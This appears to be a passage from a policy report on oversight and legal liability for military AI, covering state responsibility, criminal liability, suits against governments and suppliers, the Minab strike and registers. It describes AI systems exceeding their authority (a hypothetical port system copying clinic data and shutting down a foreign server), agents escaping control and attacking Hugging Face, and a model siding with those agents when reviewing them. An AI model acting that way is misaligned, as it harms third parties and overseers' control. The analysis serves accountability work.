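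OpenAI has a clear conflict of interest, because it sells AI to the Pentagon and would also be equipping the people who judge how the Pentagon uses it. An oversight body that built its methods around free credits might hesitate to criticise the supplier, or find it expensive to switch when the credits ran out. The technical problem may be worse, because OpenAI's own model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents that broke into Hugging Face when it reviewed them. A congressional tool built on the same model could excuse the same faults.

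The programme has some safeguards. OpenAI promises that the institutions will keep control of the evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". It also accepts that public bodies, not OpenAI, should judge whether the government acted lawfully. The training is probably worth taking. But $5 million is one-fortieth of the $200 million ceiling on a single Pentagon AI contract. A legislature that wants independent tools should pay for them itself, and it should test any tool with planted violations, including some by the supplier's own models.

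GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) sets rules for the agency's own use of AI. A person must review AI-generated material before it informs an audit, the material must rest on sources that GAO can verify, and GAO must disclose the use of AI. Under the strategy, AI cannot replace evidence from site visits and direct observation. This rule is sensible for secret work because the agency under audit supplies most of the documents.

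GAO rates its own progress in each of five areas as either "foundational", meaning exploratory, or "developing". It rates its data and infrastructure as foundational, the lower of the two. Many of the policies in the strategy are still plans.

The Pentagon also uses AI to draft reports to Congress. At a Hudson Institute event on 12 June 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of an employee who must write a report to Congress every year. He said the employee can load the papers into GenAI.mil and have it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). When asked about false output and disengaged staff, Michael pointed to written policies and an hour of training, for which 50,000 people had signed up. He compared the rules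 to those for a web browser.

AI could save the Pentagon a lot of time in writing reports for Congress. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and now requires about 1,400. If each took 200 hours and AI cut that to five, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 people. Many of these reports are routine, and Congress might get them sooner.

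But officials also find out what their department is doing by writing reports. An employee who spends weeks collecting answers may discover that two offices describe the same system differently. A model that drafts from earlier papers may repeat their mistakes, as NSA staff did for more than two years with the false description of the alert list. If committee staff then use AI to summarise the draft, an error could pass from the agency's files to a senator's briefing without anyone checking it.

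Congress could apply GAO's rules to the reports it receives. The Pentagon would have to disclose where AI drafted the text, link each factual claim to a source, and name an official who had checked it. A committee could then pick a few reports each year and question the named officials in closed hearings, where they could not use the AI system.

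## Assigning legal responsibility when the system causes harm

A committee that reads the port system's log may learn exactly what happened but have no power to compensate the clinic's patients or punish anyone. Compensation and punishment require a legal rule connecting the harm to a state, a person or a company. The main routes are claims between states, criminal prosecution, lawsuits for compensation, and discipline or dismissal. Lawyers wrote most of these rules for human decisions, so they may not cover an act that no person chose.

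### State responsibility

A state is responsible under international law when it breaches an international obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat many of them as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as an army or a ministry, counts as the state's own. Article 7 applies this even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. The principle is older than the articles. In the Youmans case of 1926, a claims commission held Mexico liable for the death of an American in a mob attack that Mexican soldiers joined when they should have protected him.

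The server shutdown counts as an act of the state whether lawyers describe the port system as an organ or as a tool. If the system is an organ, Article 7 covers the shutdown even though nobody ordered it. If it is a tool, the shutdown is the act of the cyber command, just as a missile strike is the act of the army that fired the missile. "Tool" fits better, because organs are generally people or institutions with official status under national law, and no state is known to have given a language model that status.

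A government might find it easier to disown the act if a contractor ran the system. Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its control, but the commission's commentary says that a state giving them lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Article 5 makes it harder to disown the act where national law has empowered the contractor to exercise governmental authority, because Article 7 then applies to the contractor too.

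The allied government would also have to identify an obligation that the shutdown breached. Many states hold that disabling a computer on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, but Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty does not create a separate rule against such acts in cyberspace. The state that ran the system might plead necessity, which requires that the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That plea would probably fail, because the system could have blocked the server's connections at the edge of the port's network.

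A successful claim entitles the injured state to reparation, which can mean money, an apology or the restoration of what it lost. Individuals usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim and pass on the money. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, although the ship's partly automated combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal responsibility.

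### Criminal liability

A prosecutor normally has to prove that a person did something prohibited with a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Many national laws also punish recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk.

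Suppose the command ran 300 exercises, the system shut down foreign servers in 30 of them, and the commander read the results and deployed the system unchanged. A shutdown would still be unlikely in any one incident, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the commander knew it would happen. The commander might have been reckless, though. The exercises would be the main evidence of recklessness, so a commander who never tested the system would be harder to convict. A legislature could correct this by making it an offence to deploy such a system without testing it.

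Commanders can also be guilty because of what their subordinates did. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it for investigation;
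- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

An AI system does not fit the role of the subordinate. It can kill a civilian, but a war crime requires a guilty mind, and no court has found that software has one. Article 28 does not apply unless a subordinate has committed a crime, no matter how careless the supervision was. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015) and used it to argue for a ban.

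Some proposed reforms would keep the commander's duty but drop the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime. A commander would then be liable for harm that would have been a crime if a soldier had caused it knowingly. Other proposals would extend direct liability for war crimes to recklessness, a possibility the legal scholar Marta Bo examined in 2021 for the crime of attacking civilians. A legislature could also create a separate offence of recklessly deploying or supervising an autonomous system. "Should have known" is a harsh standard when even the developer could not have predicted the act. The separate offence seems the fairest reform because it punishes what the commander did, such as ignoring test results or leaving the system running after the first report of harm.

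In the port case, a prosecutor would have to use domestic law, because shutting down an ally's server in peacetime is not a war crime. The federal Wiretap Act punishes intentional interception, but the officer who typed "keep the port's networks running" did not intend to intercept anything. Military law comes closer to covering the officer's conduct, because an American service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence. A conviction would give the patients a public finding of fault but probably no money.

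### Suing the government

The United States cannot be sued without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to suits over many injuries that government employees negligently cause. An AI system is not an employee, so a claimant has to find a human mistake, such as giving the port system a credential for a foreign server. The claimant also cannot argue that anyone who runs a dangerous machine must pay for whatever it does. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), which concerned damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the act does not allow liability without fault.

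Three exceptions to the act matter most here:

- **Discretionary functions.** The government is immune for choices that involve judgement about policy. It loses this protection if an employee broke a specific, mandatory rule.
- **Combat.** The government is immune for the combatant activities of its forces in time of war.
- **Foreign claims.** The government is immune for injuries suffered in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this even where officials had planned the act in the United States.

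The first exception gives ministries a financial reason to keep their standing instructions vague. If the command had written "never give the system credentials for computers abroad" and an engineer gave it some anyway, the exception would not protect the government, but it probably would if the instructions had said only "use good judgement". A legislature that wants precise instructions may therefore have to require them by statute.

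The clinic's patients could also sue under section 2712 of Title 18, which lets people recover at least $10,000 each from the United States for wilful violations of the wiretapping statutes. If 4,000 patients won, the government would owe at least $40 million. But they would have to show that somebody acted wilfully, which is difficult when the system copied the data without being told to.

The person whose ambulance did not come cannot sue under the 1946 act because they live abroad and the foreign-claims exception applies. The Foreign Claims Act lets the military pay foreign residents for damage from its noncombat activities, but those residents cannot sue if it refuses. For harm in combat, commanders can sometimes make condolence payments. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments, on several conditions, including that a commander judges the recipient to be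 friendly to the United States.

A claimant can rarely sue the officer personally, because federal law generally substitutes the government for an employee who was doing official work. Secrecy can defeat even a valid claim. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had abducted by mistake, sued in an American court in 2005, but the court dismissed the case because hearing it would have exposed state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, which had handed him over to the CIA, to pay him €60,000.

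In Britain, patients could more easily seek redress for the copied data by complaining to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence, order the destruction of records and award compensation. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must also tell people about a serious error that harmed them, if disclosure is in the public interest.

### Suing the supplier

A victim who cannot sue the government may sue the company that supplied the system. The company's main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier has a defence if:

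1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limits how far contractors can extend that defence. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked under the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb on the base and killed five people. The Army found that Fluor had supervised him so poorly that he could check out tools he did not need and walk around undetected for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor. A lower court dismissed the case because it held that federal law barred suits over combat activities under military command. In April 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed, ruling six to three that such suits can go ahead when the government neither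 ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct.

This helps victims of an AI system that acts by itself, because a supplier will find it hard to present an act that nobody ordered as the military's own decision. The judgment also repeats an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The maker must still comply with state safety law on how it builds the unit. A contract that specifies what a language model must be able to do, but not how it chooses among actions, looks similar. *Boyle* also generally gives no defence for a stock product. The supplier would have a stronger defence if the Pentagon had written the instruction that caused the harm, or had ordered the removal of a safeguard after a warning.

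Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that state courts would now second-guess military decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the dissenters also feared that lawsuits would expose sensitive documents and discourage companies from supporting combat operations. Congress could restore the broader immunity by statute, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing. If it gave AI suppliers that immunity, victims would lose one of their few ways to seek compensation for acts the government did not order, so Congress ought to provide another.

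Victims of a military attack have a harder time winning in court. Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and the makers of Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). *Hencely* concerned an injured American soldier and a contractor that had disobeyed instructions, so a court could still rule that choosing a target is the military's own decision, even when software recommended the target.

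European law will soon require less proof from people injured by defective software. A directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 counts software as a product, so injured people will have to prove the defect and that it caused their injury, but not negligence. The directive probably would not cover a model that a company supplied only to the US military, because the company never put it on the European market.

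### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed a system of "war torts", in which states would compensate civilians for harm in armed conflict. In a 2016 article she applied the idea to serious violations of the laws of war that autonomous weapons cause without anyone intending them. Her *War Torts* (2022) would also make states pay for lawful attacks that harm civilians. A victim would not have to prove that anyone committed a crime.

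Space law offers a precedent for holding a government liable without proof that anyone was careless. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada sought about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

Many victims now receive nothing, so any enforceable payment would give a ministry more reason to take care, even if rich states treated compensation as a price for killing civilians. The more serious difficulty is getting states to agree, since those that fight most would pay most. Secrecy is another, because a family cannot claim for a death that no government admits causing. A national legislature could start with a smaller fund for harm by its own AI systems and let an independent body read the logs and decide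 claims. That fund could also cover peacetime operations such as the port operation, which war torts would not.

### California's test of foreseeability

Negligence law asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger and taken precautions. A well-known American formula, from a 1947 case about a barge in New York Harbor, treats a defendant as negligent if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that checking which services run on foreign servers would cost the command $50,000 a year, and that without the check there is one chance in 200 each year of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so omitting the check would be negligent. If nobody could have foreseen the danger, *P* would look close to zero and the command would escape liability.

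*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an accident can be legally foreseeable even when the software that caused it surprises its own developers. The law generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not that anyone predicted exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which the paper cites, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that Post Office workers had left open. The explosion was unexpected, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the boy won. The paper adds that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions now put other deployers on notice.

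California is testing a version of this argument in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. The complaint alleges that the company missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

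California's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may never rule on negligence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. It also complained that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. That complaint may be fair, but saying that other laboratories found the same problem could weaken an argument that the attack was unforeseeable.

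A ruling against OpenAI would not bind the Pentagon, which has immunities that a company lacks. But it could influence lawsuits against military suppliers, and officials would find it harder to claim that no one could have imagined a similar escape.

### Discipline, dismissal and resignation

Employers and parliaments can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. A superior can reprimand an officer or remove them from command for poor supervision, including of a system that acted by itself. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

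In a parliamentary system, a minister may have to resign over a failure that subordinates caused. In October 2017 the Dutch defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, and the chief of defence, Tom Middendorp, stepped down after an investigation into a mortar accident that had killed two Dutch soldiers in Mali. The ministry had bought the shells in a hurry without proper safety checks, though neither official had ordered anyone to use a defective shell. The same reasoning would apply to a minister whose department deployed an untested AI system.

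The U.S. Congress can remove a defense secretary only by impeachment, not by a vote of no confidence. Conviction requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so in practice the president decides whether a secretary stays. A secretary's dismissal or resignation also does not compensate the victims, and it can end an inquiry early if legislators lose interest once the secretary has left.

### The responsibility gap

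Some philosophers think better-fitting laws would not fully solve the problem. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can control. In his view, nobody sufficiently controls a machine that learns its behaviour, because its maker cannot predict what it will do and its operator cannot correct it in time. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that for some harms no person can fairly be held responsible.

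Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine, and found a problem with each. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

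A common reply is that whoever deploys an unpredictable system accepts the risk. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will fall short and is responsible for the decision to fire near a village. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it became less fair as weapons made more of their own choices. His point is strong for a junior officer who was told to use the system, but much weaker for the people who decided how much discretion to give it. In the port case, the decision to give the system a credential for a foreign server was entirely under human control.

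Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest filling the responsibility gap by having a person of high enough rank agree, before deployment, to answer for whatever the system does. Agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone guilty, so the agreement is a poor basis for prison. It is a good basis for resignation, though, since ministers already accept office on those terms. The agreement would also give that person a reason to refuse a system that had not been tested properly.

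Blame for a system's failure may fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver's phone had been streaming a television show. The driver was at fault, but so were the people who relied on one bored person as the last safeguard. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

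The port's duty officer is in a similar position, because the alert came only after the server was down. Disciplining the officer would do nothing about the credential or the loosely worded order.

### Registers of responsible persons

A register could establish in advance who is legally responsible for a system. Blycha and colleagues propose one as part of the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a design that combines software with legal instruments. They argue that current technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to let it act.

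Under AULA, an organisation registers each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable contracts and other instruments are cryptographically attached to the system. Before the system acts, software checks the proposed act against those instruments and the law in force. AULA also provides a way to revoke the system's authority and, for defence, an Accountable Officer in the chain of command.

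The check would be most useful for rules that software can apply exactly. For example, it could have stopped the port system from using a credential outside the port's network. It would be less reliable at deciding whether copying a clinic's traffic was "necessary", for the same reasons a law-following AI system can misread the law. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, defence use and testing in practice among the limits and open questions.

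A register also creates no liability by itself. It could tell the allied government whom to ask about the shutdown, but the foreign-claims exception would still stop the ambulance caller's suit. A "legal person" can be an organisation as well, so an entry naming only "the Department of Defense" would add nothing. For a military system, each entry should name:

- the official who approved the system, with the approved uses and the expiry date;
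- the commander with power to narrow its permissions or suspend it;
- the supplier, and anyone who adapted the model;
- the dates on which each person took over and left.

The dates matter because officers change posts every few years, and the person in charge during an incident may have inherited an earlier officer's mistake. To avoid creating a crumple zone, the ministry should register only people who had the authority and the time to refuse. An inspector general should hold a copy of the register, as with the log.

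### The Minab school strike

A recent case shows how these rules work when the facts remain secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

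President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. Hegseth told a television interviewer in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Airwars notes that by June the government had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not officially admitted harming civilians.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, received the investigators' findings in April. Its commander told Congress in May that the inquiry was nearly over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the document until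 after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon may have published it since.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation published in September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives a detailed summary:

- American databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that did not feed the main database.
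- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
- American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir, to prepare in minutes target lists that had once taken hours.
- Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not.

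Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a feature to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. American courts generally would not let the families use that improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective, because allowing such evidence could discourage companies from fixing problems.

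Anthropic's Claude was among the models available through Maven. Dario Amodei said in June that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model, so it cannot settle the question.

Other accounts put less weight on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, cites sources who said people had made the mistake. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) holds the Pentagon responsible and compares Minab with the Kunduz and Kabul strikes. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because relying too much on software is also a human decision. The public still does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only passed on an old entry, whether any language model processed it, or what the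 approving officers saw and how long they spent on it.

If American forces fired the missiles, their conduct is attributable to the United States, whatever software they used. Its legality depends largely on whether they took feasible steps to verify the target. The analyst's 2019 note and the reviewers' absence would be important evidence. Human Rights Watch has called for a war crimes investigation, but a prosecutor would have to prove more than a careless mistake. The families could not realistically sue the United States, because the combat and foreign-claims exceptions both apply, and a suit against Palantir would have to overcome *Koohi*.

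Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. These changes could catch another outdated entry, but staff could also repeat the original mistake if they assume that the new software will detect whatever they miss.

### Who could be liable in the port case

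The table assumes that the command is American, the clinic is in the United States, and the incident took place in peacetime. The intruder broke the law first and could be liable for much of the damage, but somebody would have to find the intruder.

| Act | Who could be liable | Rule | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the intruder | The United States, if a mistaken block injured someone at the port | Federal Tort Claims Act | Discretionary-function exception |
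| Copies the clinic's data | The United States, to the patients | Section 2712 of Title 18 | Proof that somebody acted wilfully |
| | The officer who gave the order | Wiretap Act | No intent to intercept |
| | The commander or engineer who allowed the access | Dereliction of duty, if a service member; otherwise workplace discipline | Proof of neglect |
| | The supplier, to the patients | State negligence or product liability law | *Boyle*, if the Pentagon specified the behaviour; proof of a defect |
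| Shuts down the foreign server | The United States, to the allied government | State responsibility, Articles 4 and 7 | Disagreement over sovereignty; no court without American consent |
| | The United States, to the ambulance caller | Foreign Claims Act | The military decides whether to pay |
| | The commander | Command responsibility | Does not apply, because no subordinate committed a war crime |
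| | Whoever gave the system the foreign credential | Dereliction of duty or workplace discipline | Proof that the person broke a rule or was careless |
| | The supplier, to the caller | Negligence or product liability law in either country | Proof of a defect and of what the delay caused |
| | The defense secretary | Dismissal or impeachment | Depends on the president or two-thirds of the Senate |
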